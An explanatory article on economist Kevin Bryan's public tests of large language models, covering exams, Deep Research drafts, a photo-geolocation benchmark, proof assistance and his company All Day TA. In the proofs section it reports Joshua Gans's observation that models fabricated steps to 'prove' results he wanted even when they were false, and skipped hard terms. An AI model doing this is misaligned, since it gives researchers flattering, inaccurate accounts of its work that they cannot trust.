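# Kevin Bryan's public commentary on what large language models can do

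## Who Kevin Bryan is and how to read his tests

Kevin Bryan is an economist of innovation at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also commented publicly on what large language models (LLMs) can do. LLMs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and code. Bryan tests them informally by giving them tasks he knows well from research or teaching and posting his verdicts, mostly on Twitter/X as @Afinetheorem.

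Bryan is an applied game theorist by training, with a doctorate from Northwestern University, according to CABE's *Kevin Bryan*, a short biography from the Canadian Association for Business Economics. He studies innovation policy, how firms integrate AI and how entrepreneurs perform. He was working on AI before ChatGPT came out. Causal Claims' *Kevin A. Bryan* lists a 2020 paper with Susan Athey and Joshua Gans on how to divide decisions between people and AI. He is also chief economist of the Toronto branch of Creative Destruction Lab, a startup program that has run an accelerator for deep learning companies since 2016. In a 2026 interview with the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, he said he edits a journal of the American Economic Association, without naming it.

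Many economists first knew him as a blogger. A Fine Theorem, his blog about microeconomic theory, began as notes on the papers he was reading for his PhD. For years he wrote up about a hundred papers a year, plus long pieces on the winners of the Nobel Prize and the Clark Medal. According to a CV from the Rotman School of Management, the blog had nearly a million hits. Two Nobel laureates read what he had written about them and asked him to read drafts of their prize speeches. He told Justified Posteriors that he had a reputation for reading across every field and not being shy about his opinions, and his AI posts are similarly wide-ranging and opinionated.

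He also saw the technology early. The Toronto program had dealt with OpenAI for years before ChatGPT, so Bryan and his colleagues had used earlier versions of GPT, and startups building on language models had been coming through the program since 2017. In a lecture for Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series that published the transcript, he recalled that they were still amazed on the day ChatGPT appeared. Because they knew the previous model, their amazement is better evidence of a jump than that of people who had never seen one. Prominent economists were by then discussing AI in the series. Princeton BCF, the finance center that runs it, lists Bryan's lecture that year beside talks by Daron Acemoglu and Chad Jones.

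### His commercial interests

Bryan makes money from AI as chief executive of All Day TA, which he founded with Gans, a Rotman colleague. The company sells AI teaching assistants and quizzes that professors load with their own course material. Prices start at $100 per course. Gans wrote in *Introducing All Day TA* that the two put up their own money and time. Bryan told Justified Posteriors that the company sells to "a hundred-plus" universities, while its website advertises more than 250. The difference may depend on whether the count includes only universities that signed a contract or also those where a single professor has an account.

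Bryan's financial interest is not simply in praising AI, because his company, All Day TA, does better if universities believe that LLMs can teach but that ordinary ChatGPT teaches badly. In a December 2024 lecture, which Markus' Academy's *AI for Economics Education* (2024) summarizes, he cited a field experiment in which students with access to GPT-4 did 18% worse than a control group, and he offered All Day TA as the remedy. Five months later, Bryan (2025) posted a graph on Bluesky from a study of Nigerian schoolchildren who had learned a great deal with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, and gave it as the reason he had started the company. Both findings about general-purpose chatbots can be right, since a lot depends on how students use them, but the bad result and the good one both became arguments for All Day TA.

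He is open about this. One of his posts about the company's quizzes begins, "I know it's my company." Still, his claims about AI in education deserve more skepticism than, say, his assessment of a model's attempt at a proof, where All Day TA has little at stake.

His ties to AI labs are harder to adjust for. He told Justified Posteriors that he had written benchmark questions for one of the big labs. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Separately, he visited a lab with a few other economists and saw unreleased technology. This access makes him better informed, but it depends on the goodwill of companies whose products he judges. Because he named neither lab, readers cannot tell which of his assessments to treat with extra caution.

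### Chatbots, reasoning models and agents

Bryan has been posting long enough that "AI" refers to a different kind of system in his early comments than in his recent ones.

The first tool was the chatbot, which, as Bryan explained to Markus' Academy, predicts the next word from the words before it, with a little noise added. Earlier language models did this too, but people mostly used them to continue a piece of text, often through code. ChatGPT let anyone ask a question in plain language, get an answer and ask a follow-up. In slides for a Brookings talk, the economist Anton Korinek called models of this class, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Bing and Bard, "eerily human-like" and placed them in a new paradigm, separate from the deep learning of the 2010s (Korinek 2023). ChatGPT was still severely limited by later standards. In May 2023 the standard model could hold about 2,500 words of a conversation,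 and it could not run code or search the web. Bryan advised economists never to use it for math. If asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers, it would give a wrong answer, because nobody had ever written that product down. He expected web search and code execution to arrive soon (Markus' Academy, *A User's Guide to GPT and LLMs for Economic Research*, 2023).

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 of 2024 and its successor o3, works through intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, find the mistake and start again before the user sees an answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot is committed from its first word. Users of the first chatbots had to prompt them to get a weak version of this. When Bryan asked GPT-4 to draw a supply and demand chart in 2023, he told it to think step by step, and he advised researchers to send a second query asking whether the first answer was correct.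 Developers later trained models to do this kind of thing without such prompts. The gain is greatest in problems where every step has to be right, which is why Bryan, who once told economists to avoid using models for mathematics, now regularly asks models to do it.

An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter and choosing each step after looking at the result of the last. An early example is Deep Research, the OpenAI tool of February 2025 that Bryan tried on research tasks. It used o3 to research a question on the web for up to half an hour and delivered a report with citations. Someone testing an agent therefore judges a finished piece of work, including the choices the system made along the way. In June 2026 Bryan (2026) commented on data in which agents had become far more common than the chat window among the most advanced users, including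 almost everyone inside OpenAI, but were still very rare among ordinary users. He attributed part of the difference to the contracts that institutions sign. A reader who knows AI from a chat window may therefore doubt one of his recent reports simply because it describes a system they don't use.

### What a posted test can and cannot show

A posted success shows that a model did a particular task at least once. That refutes the view that models cannot do the task, and many people held such views in late 2022, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Likewise, a posted failure doesn't show how often the model would fail.

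Part of the trouble is that the author chooses what to post. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, someone who tries ten such problems has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Selection can also make models look weaker. Bryan wrote benchmark questions in March 2026 that were meant to defeat the models, and he told Justified Posteriors that he was running out of questions they couldn't answer. A person who saw only the few that still worked would think the models much weaker than Bryan does. The investigative group Bellingcat avoided this problem when it measured how well LLMs can work out where a photo was taken. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, it ran 500 tests across models from several companies, with Google Lens as a comparison, so that no single lucky guess could determine the result.

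Luck also affects the answer to a single question. Because of the added noise, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same request, and small changes of wording matter more than one would expect. Bryan told Markus' Academy about computer science papers in which trivial differences between prompts moved a model's agreement with the correct answers from 60% to 99%. In a single run, a model at 60% and a model at 99% would usually produce the same screenshot. A test posted from one run therefore has no safeguard against luck. Bryan uses one in his own research. To classify why patents cite scientific articles, he wrote three versions of the prompt and took the majority answer, at a total cost of about a third of a cent.

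The grader usually knows that a machine wrote the answer. This could bias the grade either way, since an enthusiast is impressed that a computer managed it at all and a skeptic looks for errors. Bryan once avoided this problem, more or less as a joke. Before his 2023 lecture began, the audience answered four multiple-choice questions, treating the last one like the others. He then told them that ChatGPT had written it, through software he had built. Nobody was grading the questions, so this is weak evidence about their quality, but it does show that a blind comparison takes little work. The tester only has to mix the model's answers with people's and hide the labels until the grading is done.

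Finally, the question may resemble something in the training data, so a right answer could reflect recall more than skill. Bryan's favorite example is an outline map of Europe on which someone colored part of the Bay of Biscay as if it were land, then asked a model what an arrow on the map pointed to. A person who knows geography says that it is the Bay of Biscay, strangely colored. Models had trouble, which Bryan explained by saying that they had hardly ever seen such a map. The weakness would not have shown on an ordinary map. Bellingcat had the same concern when it repeated its photo test, so it left out five pictures that it had published in its first article. The risk is especially high with exam questions and famous puzzles, because many copies of them are online with solutions.

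### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks deal with most of these problems, but they can only include questions that can be scored. In GeoBench, as Epoch AI describes it, models see photographs from known locations and have to name the country and coordinates. The score depends on whether the country is right and how many kilometers the guess is from the true location, so nobody has to judge the answers. In May 2025 Bryan pointed out that road markings and words on signs make such photos much easier to place, and he published a harder benchmark of the same type.

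Most of an economist's work can't be checked against a known answer. An expert has to read the result to judge whether a literature review has found the papers that matter, or whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time. The best example is a proof for one of Bryan's papers that he had been stuck on for years. He gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model, which could not prove the result either. But its write-up contained a theorem he had never seen about polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of polygons, and he used it to finish the proof himself. A benchmark would have marked the model's answer wrong, even though for Bryan it was among the more useful things a colleague could have done.

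This strength is limited by the expert's knowledge. Bryan said in the same interview that if he were shown twenty pieces of writing on chemistry, he could pick the best written but not the one that matters. His verdicts on economic theory, innovation and the history of economics should therefore count for more than his remarks on, say, medicine.

The other advantage is that an expert can try a model on the day it comes out, while a careful comparison takes weeks and is soon out of date. Bellingcat had to repeat its 500-test study after two months because companies had released new models, including GPT-5. Until a careful comparison appears, posts like Bryan's are much of the evidence outsiders have apart from the developer's own announcement.

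### How the record survives

Nobody has collected Bryan's tests in one place. Many of his X posts survive because newsletters and blogs quoted them. Marginal Revolution's *Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans have a new AI educational project* (2024), for example, reproduces his note announcing All Day TA. One public archive holds five of his X posts from late June to mid-July 2026, but only one, about agents, deals with how people use AI. The others cover topics such as Chinese carmakers and the population of San Francisco. A set of Bluesky posts from March to November 2025 is also available, but it includes only the first post of each thread, and threads run to as many as ten posts. The first post about his photo benchmark gives the motive and a link but no scores.

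The record of his spoken comments is more complete. The 2023 lecture has an unedited machine transcript, which mistranscribes "stochastic parrots," a common put-down of LLMs, as "stochastic parents." The 2026 podcast also has a full transcript, which includes his longest statement of where he thinks AI is going.

The missing parts are mostly those someone else would need to repeat a test: the exact prompt, the settings, the model's full answer and the number of attempts. Bryan chose which results to post, and an editor then chose which posts were striking enough to quote, so dull results and ordinary failures could have been left out at either stage.

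## Exams and the first chatbots, 2022 to 2023

Bryan's first widely quoted comment on ChatGPT was a tweet within days of its release: "You can no longer give take-home exams/homework." He found it "frankly better than the average MBA at this point," even on questions that combined knowledge from several fields. The Atlantic's *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay?* (2022) quoted the tweet the following week but did not include the questions he had asked, so readers cannot judge how hard they were.

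The claim about take-home exams needs less evidence than the claim about MBA students. A take-home exam stops working once a chatbot can write a passing answer that the instructor can't tell from a student's, even if that answer is no better than average. Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?* describes the closest test of the MBA claim. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor, gave ChatGPT five questions on operations management and graded it between B and B-minus. It did very well on a question about bottlenecks and worst on one that needed simple arithmetic. That grade is a pass but probably not above average, because low grades are rare in MBA programs. In February 2025, in a post mainly about research papers, Bryan recalled having said that undergraduates "could AI their way to a B," which is more modest than the tweet and fits Terwiesch's grade better.

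### Economists grade the chatbots

Over the next few months, other economists gave chatbots their own exams, though none of them was replying to Kevin Bryan. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University wrote *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* to test his colleague Alex Tabarrok's claim that AI already beat most of their economics students. Caplan had predicted a C-minus. Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reported a score of zero in *ChatGPT fails economics* on his blog, The Big Questions. When readers suggested that he had used an old model, he followed up with *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Nick Huntington-Klein, posting as nickchk (2023), tried two midterms from his introductory microeconomics course. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, used a standardized multiple-choice test that American colleges have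 given for more than 50 years.

| Grader | Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Labor economics midterm | 31/100 (D) | 73/100 (A) | 60 earned an A |
| Landsburg | Questions from intermediate economics finals | 0/90 | 4/90 | Not given |
| nickchk | Two introductory microeconomics midterms | 63% and 68% | 90% and 95% | About 80% |
| Geerling and colleagues | Standardized test, microeconomics | 19/30 (91st percentile) | Not tried | Average 12.77 |
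| Geerling and colleagues | Standardized test, macroeconomics | 26/30 (99th percentile) | Not tried | Average 14.19 |

Some of the spread in results comes from differences between the students ChatGPT was compared with. ChatGPT got 63% on both the microeconomics half of the standardized test and Huntington-Klein's first midterm. That was far above average on the standardized test, where students who had just finished the course got fewer than 13 of 30 questions right, but well below a typical grade in Huntington-Klein's class. So a claim that ChatGPT did better than the average student means little unless we know which students and which exam.

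The type of question matters even more. A multiple-choice test rewards picking out a familiar statement, and ChatGPT was good at that, although it sometimes declared all four options correct or gave an answer that was not among them. Caplan's midterm gave only two points out of ten for a correct "true" or "false" and eight for the explanation. In Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what a named economist had written, but only three points on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages if it doesn't improve their work. It does, because the supply of mechanics falls and demand doesn't. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, replaced the scores on those two questions with the average of the other true-or-false questions. The total fell to 63.5, still an A, so recall helped GPT-4 but wasn't the only reason for its grade.

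The true-or-false format also hurt ChatGPT because it writes from left to right, so it gave its verdict before its reasoning. One of Caplan's questions asked whether it was true that students' chances of finishing college have no effect on their expected return from going. ChatGPT answered "True" and then gave a reason that supported "False." A commenter suggested asking for the relevant points first and the verdict last, so that the model could base its verdict on what it had already written.

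Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answer key. He gave it a new midterm, and it scored 74 out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Matthew Barnett had also run the original exam and graded it himself, reporting a score of 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Barnett had an interest in a high score because he had bet Caplan that an AI would get at least an A-minus on five of six midterms by January 2029, but both graders gave it an A. Their scores on individual questions differ more than their totals, partly because the model gave different answers. In Barnett's run it correctly said that evidence of severe problems in credit markets would make a selfish person more interested in education, and in Caplan's it said the reverse.

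### Why Landsburg's questions were so hard

Landsburg's questions look like textbook questions, but the textbook phrase that comes to mind leads to the wrong answer. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price, and you would enjoy either equally. Which should you buy if you care about social gain?

GPT-4 chose the pear, explaining that competitive markets are efficient and that monopolies produce too little and create a loss for society. That explanation matches the textbook, but the correct answer is the apple. Suppose both fruits cost $1. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of producing one more pear, so the pear uses up $1 worth of resources. A monopolist restricts output to keep the price above that cost, so one more apple might use up only 60 cents' worth. Since you like them equally, choosing the apple saves society 40 cents of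 resources. The monopolist keeps the 40 cents, but that is a transfer of money and uses nothing up. The underproduction that GPT-4 cited is therefore a reason to buy one more apple.

A year later Tabarrok tried the same puzzle, with the two fruits swapped, on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time. The model made the same mistake, according to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024). After several rounds of leading questions it found the right answer and explained it well, but Tabarrok pointed out that this isn't much use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

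Another question was whether inelastic demand for gasoline, meaning that buyers hardly cut back when the price rises, makes it more likely that oil companies are colluding. GPT-4's answer was yes, because they could profit from raising prices. This reasonably explains why companies would want to collude. But companies that were already colluding successfully would have kept raising the price until buyers did cut back, so inelastic demand is evidence against collusion. A commenter objected that colluding companies might hold prices down to avoid attention from antitrust authorities. Landsburg replied that he would have been delighted to see a student argue this.

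He was also a harsh grader. GPT-4 correctly calculated an amusement park's profit without an entrance fee, but he gave it no points because students should know how to do that before taking the course. Without a class average, it's hard to say how far below his students a score of 4 out of 90 is. But the apple question alone shows a weakness that the standardized test missed. It also fits with Bryan's tweet, since a chatbot could be very good at combining knowledge from several fields and still fail when a familiar phrase suggested the wrong answer.

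More recent models score much higher on exams, at least in law. In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) report that o3 got grades from B to A+ when they and their colleagues graded it on the same curve as their students. They repeated the test a year later with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. Because o3 had already received some of the highest grades available, the exams had limited room to show improvement.

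### The May 2023 lecture

In his May 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, Bryan talked more about research than exams and was more careful than in his tweet. The published summary lists six takeaways, some of which have held up much better than others.

He began with how hard it was to control what a model writes. Users could reword the request, describe the context, give examples of good answers or retrain the model on their own documents. For example, a model asked to continue "The sun" might write "rises," but if it is told that the conversation is about Hemingway, it will write "also," as in *The Sun Also Rises*. He recommended giving examples, because retraining cost thousands of dollars. Later models follow a plain description far more reliably, so researchers now need fewer of these techniques. He also said there was no point in asking a model how to prompt it, because its training data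 came from before anyone had written about the subject, which is no longer the case.

Bryan also said that the free ChatGPT was far from the best available and that serious use required code. A short program that sent requests to OpenAI gave a researcher much more control than the chat window. Code also got around the model's small memory. For example, to find the maximum height of a house in a long zoning bylaw, Bryan's program would cut the bylaw into overlapping chunks of 100 or 200 words. It would turn the question and each chunk into lists of about 1,500 numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The model would then receive only the chunks whose numbers were closest to the question's. This could find the rule even if the bylaw used the word "elevation" instead of "height."

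Much of this is obsolete for a single document, because newer models can read very long texts and chat products can run code themselves. Bryan had said he didn't know whether the memory problem would last until 2025. Sorting thousands of documents still requires a program, but the researcher no longer has to write it. In March 2025, Bryan (2025) described his first project in which he hadn't written any code by hand. Three LLMs wrote it while he reviewed each part and asked for corrections. The warning about free ChatGPT is less dated, because people who judge AI by a free chatbot are often still judging a weaker system.

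Bryan's most optimistic takeaway was that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, were mostly fixable with a second query asking the model to check its answer. If the model had listed the authors named in a text, for example, it could check the list more easily than it could extract the names, and a person could review the cases where the check failed. Bryan said he didn't worry about hallucination in his own work. His argument is convincing when the user has the source text, but less so when the model answers from memory, as ChatGPT did on Caplan's midterm when it said that Paul Krugman considered job losses from rising productivity a possible market failure. If asked to check that claim, the model might have repeated it. Web search later made the fix available to people who don't have the right document.

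His study of patents showed the low cost most clearly. Each answer from a survey of inventors had cost $40, more than 10,000 times as much as the model's majority vote. His best demonstration of quality was a page from one of his own papers that scanning had garbled. Among other errors, the scanner had read the symbol *pᵢ* as the Greek letter π. About 20 lines of code sent the text to the model, which restored the symbols and put everything into LaTeX, the typesetting system economists use. The model had not been told about the π, but it could infer the right symbol from the surrounding sentence, which described several of these quantities as independent. Bryan, who had written the original, called the result perfect.

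His last takeaway was that the technology was improving quickly, and he was soon proved right. He expected models to become good enough at mathematics to help students with derivations in 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI released o1 in 2024. His ranking of the companies was soon out of date. He called Google's Bard "embarrassingly far behind" and said that only OpenAI had a model at the frontier, but ten months later Tabarrok described Claude 3 Opus as the leading AI by many accounts.

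### Cheating and the quizzes

When a listener asked about homework, Bryan said that instructors had no way of knowing whether an LLM had written a text. A detection program might rate an essay pasted from ChatGPT as 99% likely to be machine-written, but he could get that down to 1% with a minute of extra prompting. His university had caught many students using ChatGPT in December 2022, but only because someone stood at the back of an exam room and watched their screens.

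He advised basing more of the grade on in-person work. In his own class, students could use GPT as freely as they could talk to classmates, as long as they said exactly where they had used it and didn't have it do the assignment. He admitted that this relied on trust.

Later evidence supports the warning. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Outperforms Undergrads In Intro-Level Courses, Falls Short Later* describes an experiment in which a team led by Peter Scarfe submitted more than 30 GPT-4 answers in undergraduate psychology courses. The graders, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of them, and nearly 84% got higher grades than the students' work. Bryan's own posts usually don't include blind tests like this one. Aftermath reports that the average on a take-home midterm given by a professor named Serrano was 96, when grades had traditionally been between 65 and 80. After he announced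 that the final would be in class, eighteen students dropped the course and another nine didn't show up for the final.

By 2025 Bryan had a different answer, which his company, All Day TA, sells. "Student cheat on all take-home work," he wrote that October, so the aim should be to make them learn while they do the work. The software uses a professor's lectures, slides and handouts to identify the learning goals and propose questions for the professor to approve. A student who gets a question wrong must explain their reasoning to the AI, which uses the course material to correct the mistake. The professor then gets a report on where students went wrong and why. In an early version that Bryan showed in the 2023 lecture, the AI did the explaining and the student only had to read.

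Bryan says that cheating doesn't save time on these quizzes, because he grades students on working through them, not on correct answers. This seems too optimistic. A student who copies the right answers from another chatbot never has to explain anything, and one who gets a question wrong can have the chatbot write the explanation too. Students still have an incentive to cheat, though a weaker one than on graded homework.

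Bryan's evidence for the quizzes is that students use them. One post shows a week of activity in a course at a Texas university. In another, he quotes one of his developers, who had been giving wrong answers on purpose to test the feature, then made a real mistake calculating an expected value and found it with the system's help. Neither post shows that a class learns more with the quizzes, and the experiments with schoolchildren that he has cited elsewhere tested general-purpose chatbots rather than these quizzes. A professor could test whether the quizzes work by giving them to a randomly chosen half of a class and comparing the two halves on an in-person exam.

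## Research tasks and puzzles given to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, along with comments from the economist Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author at Marginal Revolution. In OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024), he said that, as far as he could tell, o1 had a good answer to any economics question. That December he challenged his readers to stump it.

Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, tested a model with an economics question and wrote about it on the blog Econlib. He couldn't find o1, so he used the much weaker GPT-4o mini. He asked what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if oil prices rise and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose, since both quantities rise if demand has grown and fall if supply has shrunk. Even after several hints, the model answered that consumption fell while production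 rose, which is impossible in equilibrium. Sumner calls this mistake reasoning from a price change. Readers who asked o1 got the right answer, in one case after 16 seconds, and Sumner added an update. Another reader told the full GPT-4o to avoid the fallacy and got a perfect answer three times out of four.

Sumner still thought that o1 was "not a good economist," because of an essay it had written for Cowen on why inflation is hard to predict. The essay attributed the erratic link between money and the economy to changes in the velocity of money, shadow banking and global financial flows. Velocity is defined as *V = PY/M*, where *P* is the price level, *Y* real output and *M* the money supply. Unstable velocity is therefore the same thing as the erratic link, and only the other two items could help explain it. One reader objected that Cowen's prompt had asked for an editorial with a fixed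 conclusion. The reader asked o1 for the arguments on both sides of a related question, and Sumner thought the result was better than many economics students would manage.

Korinek (2024) thanks Bryan for comments on *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason*, a guide for economists. In February 2025, while describing his test of Deep Research, Bryan wrote that he had "definitely used frontier models to help prove theorems already," but he didn't name the models or the theorems. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Bryan's account of the test at length in *We're in Deep Research* (2025).

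### Two papers from Deep Research

Bryan tried the tool on the day OpenAI announced it. Tariffs were in the news, so he first asked it to use modern trade theory to write a paper on the McKinley tariff of 1890, which raised American import duties. He gave it a couple of paragraphs of guidance and asked for LaTeX and citations. The draft came from a single request, without corrections. Bryan called it "not bad" and said journals had sent him worse papers to referee.

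That standard is lower than it sounds, because journals reject many of the papers they send to referees. In the post, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Bryan also doesn't say whether he checked the citations. Even so, a student who wrote such a draft in half an hour would have impressed a supervisor.

The second task was to write a theory paper. Deep Research collected a few dozen papers, scanned them and tried to write a model that fit Bryan's description of the problem. He said the result wasn't exactly what he wanted and was "quite far away from even one novel result." It was basically a slight extension of work by Suzanne Scotchmer and Jerry Green, who wrote well-known models in the 1990s of how patents should work when one invention builds on another. Someone extending a model like that might add another firm or research stage and work out how the conclusions change. Unless the addition overturns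 a conclusion or reveals a new mechanism, a specialist could have guessed most of the result.

The difference between the two drafts makes sense, because a history paper can be useful if it brings together facts and theory that others have already published, and Deep Research was built to find and combine such material. A theory paper needs something that none of its sources contain. It also usually takes many rounds of revision, and a one-shot draft stops after the first. In a series from Markus' Academy (2026), the Princeton theorist Pietro Ortoleva compared writing theory to searching for a fixed point, because theorists keep adjusting their assumptions and results until the two fit together.

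Bryan nevertheless concluded that academia was about to get an "insane" amount of AI slop, and he was sure that people could get papers they "wrote" in a day into B-level journals. This is consistent with his low opinion of the theory draft, because less selective journals publish many competent papers with modest results, which can include slight extensions of known models. But he named no journals and reported no submissions, so the claim is a forecast based on two drafts.

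The same technology can help editors and referees cope. According to Mowshowitz's *AI 161 Part 1*, the economist John Cochrane ranked comments from an AI tool called Refine at the high end of those he gets from academics. Shruti Rajagopalan, another economist, found its feedback consistently correct. A tool like this could catch mistakes in a paper written in a day, but a correct paper can still be too dull to publish.

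Other early users of Deep Research, who tested it independently of Bryan, had mixed results. A user called Ted tried it on a complex subfield he knew well and got a summary that was 90% coherent and 10% nonsense. He thought a non-expert couldn't have told which was which. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, asked it for feedback on a draft and found that it repeatedly attributed claims to him that he hadn't made. Steve Sokolowski, who was suing a company, had it argue for dismissing his case. Its arguments were weak where they relied on Reddit and on articles that lawyers write to attract clients, and better where they relied on case law. A user could tell the tool to avoid the weaker sources.

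Another user, Siebe, pointed out that people who praise a summary of an unfamiliar field can't know whether it is good. Bryan mostly avoids this problem because he works on innovation and knows the theory well enough to recognize a reworking of Scotchmer and Green in a draft that a student might have thought was original.

### An altered riddle and unfamiliar photographs

In June 2025 Bryan published an example of o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer, failing an altered riddle. The model gave the memorized answer to the original. His Bay of Biscay example shows the same weakness. Extra reasoning steps don't help much if the model has mistaken the question for a more famous one.

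Bryan dealt with memorization more systematically in his photo test, HardGeoBench. He collected 80 photographs from around the world, some of them 20 years old. They came from private collections and none were online, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. He removed the metadata, which can include the exact coordinates, and 95% of the pictures had no text or road markings. A model had to rely on things like plants, buildings and terrain. He also held back additional photographs. If a later model did much better on the original 80 than on those, he would have reason to suspect that the originals had leaked into its training data.

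His posts don't give scores. With 80 photographs, a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so even with scores the test could distinguish a strong model from a weak one but not two models of similar skill.

A later benchmark, *GeoRC*, also compared the models' explanations with those of human experts. Leading closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rivaled the experts at finding the location but were worse at giving reasons that someone could check. The explanations from the open models Llama and Qwen were only slightly better than those made up by a language model that was given the location but not the photo. A correct answer on a test like Bryan's thus shows that a model can find the place, but an investigator who needs to defend the answer would still have to support it with evidence.

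### Help with proofs

Bryan's best result from a reasoning model was a polytope theorem he needed, which GPT-5.4 Pro gave him in an unsuccessful proof. He told Justified Posteriors that he felt like a father beating his teenage kid at basketball, very happy but aware that it might be the last time.

For the 2025 theory paper from Deep Research, Bryan supplied the idea and the tool tried to produce the result. In 2026 the model supplied an ingredient from another part of mathematics, and Bryan produced the result. The second approach makes good use of a model trained on far more text than any one economist has read, but it requires someone who can tell which part of an unsuccessful attempt is worth keeping.

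Joshua Gans, Bryan's co-founder at All Day TA, had come to rely on these models in theory work by mid-2025. In *Working within Reason*, Gans estimated that he was more productive than ever, with several papers written using AI from the start, two of them already published. He argued that most economic theory is applied mathematics with long stretches of routine algebra. He enjoyed defining the problem and working out the intuition, but he used to spend hours making and finding errors in the algebra.

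Gans also described his AI research assistant as "cheap, enthusiastic, bold and stochastically incompetent." When a calculation got hard, the models would propose ignoring a troublesome term, even though they could have done the full calculation. Worse, they would make mistakes to prove what Gans wanted, even if it was false, so he learned to hide the answer he expected. The same precaution is useful for anyone repeating Bryan's tests, because a prompt that describes the desired theorem may produce a convincing proof of something false. Gans thought that Claude 4 Opus was already much better at checking its own work.

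Weinhold (2026) describes a later case that relied more heavily on the models than Bryan did. An applied economist with no training in formal mathematics worked with two LLMs for two weeks and produced what the participants believe are valid proofs of two theorems in mathematical economics. The first theorem covers independent values, and the second extends it to positively correlated values. A third AI joined later as a hostile auditor. The models supplied most of the mathematical skill and much of the checking, whereas Bryan needed years of experience to use the polytope result.

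### What economists should work on

Bryan concludes that skill at algebra, once a great advantage for a young theorist, is "worthless now." He told Justified Posteriors that PhD students who specialize in solving models won't get jobs because AI is better at it.

Bryan still wants economists to write models, since someone has to decide what goes into them, though an AI can do much of the algebra once the problem is set up. In one of his own problems, he chose the goal of making AI as productive as possible without reducing workers' total wages. He took a standard model of capital taxation, added a condition on total wages, and limited what the government could know about which capital is AI. The resulting tax policy looked nothing like the current proposals.

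Other work becomes more valuable because AI complements it. Bryan's main example is field experiments inside companies, much more ambitious than today's. An AI can help design such an experiment and analyze the data, but a person has to persuade the company to take part and keep the project going for months. He expects "high-paced managerial types" to do better in academia than they used to.

This recommendation is surprising from Bryan, who wrote after Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the Nobel Prize for their experimental work on poverty that diagnosing small problems was a fine job for World Bank staff but a crazy use of leading scholars. When Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, asked about the contradiction, Bryan answered that he believes in comparative advantage and that AI has changed the relative prices. Fradkin also defended the prizewinners, saying that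 social science has no agreed standard for what deserves study, so famous economists who run experiments give others permission to do the same. Bryan accepted the point about permission but said the question now was what to do with AI. Unlike most of the economists in this debate, Fradkin was replying to Bryan directly.

Bryan also expects taste, or knowing what matters and why, to gain value. He sees little value in experiments that give people a ten-minute task, let some of them use the AI of 2025 and measure the difference, because he thinks nobody will read them in five years. He recommends reading more papers to develop taste. Fradkin suggested talking to an AI about the papers instead. Bryan also tells graduate students to read the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay predicting very rapid AI progress, and to ask whether their dissertation would still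 be valuable if the prediction is right.

That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with his confidence in taste. If AI improves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, it may learn to pick good questions as well. Bryan says an AI can recognize a good paper, but not one that suits a particular researcher's interests, because it doesn't keep learning from the people it works with. His case for taste depends on this current limitation, which he accepts continual learning could change. His argument about algebra is stronger because it relies on something the models can already do.

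In September 2025, Bryan's school added three experimental sessions on research technology to its mathematics boot camp for PhD students. Bryan taught one on version control, LaTeX and AI.

### Research without research assistants

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has made a similar argument about one workplace. In October 2026 he told Axios that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over 20 staff members with current or future PhDs. Furman (2026) writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that the reaction was generally negative, even among friends and former colleagues.

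Furman regretted choosing such a provocative example but made the stronger claim that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of roughly 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI directed by senior economists could also do 95% of his earlier job as a junior staffer there under President Clinton, which involved writing memos, tracking data and drafting reports. He considers the chair's job safer because it consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony. For the same reason, he expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, who spend much of their time building coalitions, to be safer than some senior economists at his old council.

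Furman was not replying to Bryan, but the two agree that the type of task matters more than seniority or intelligence. His argument also raises a problem for Bryan's advice. Furman says he wouldn't be the person he is today without his junior job and the mentoring that came with it. If economists develop judgment by doing routine work, giving that work to AI could leave fewer people with the taste Bryan values so highly.

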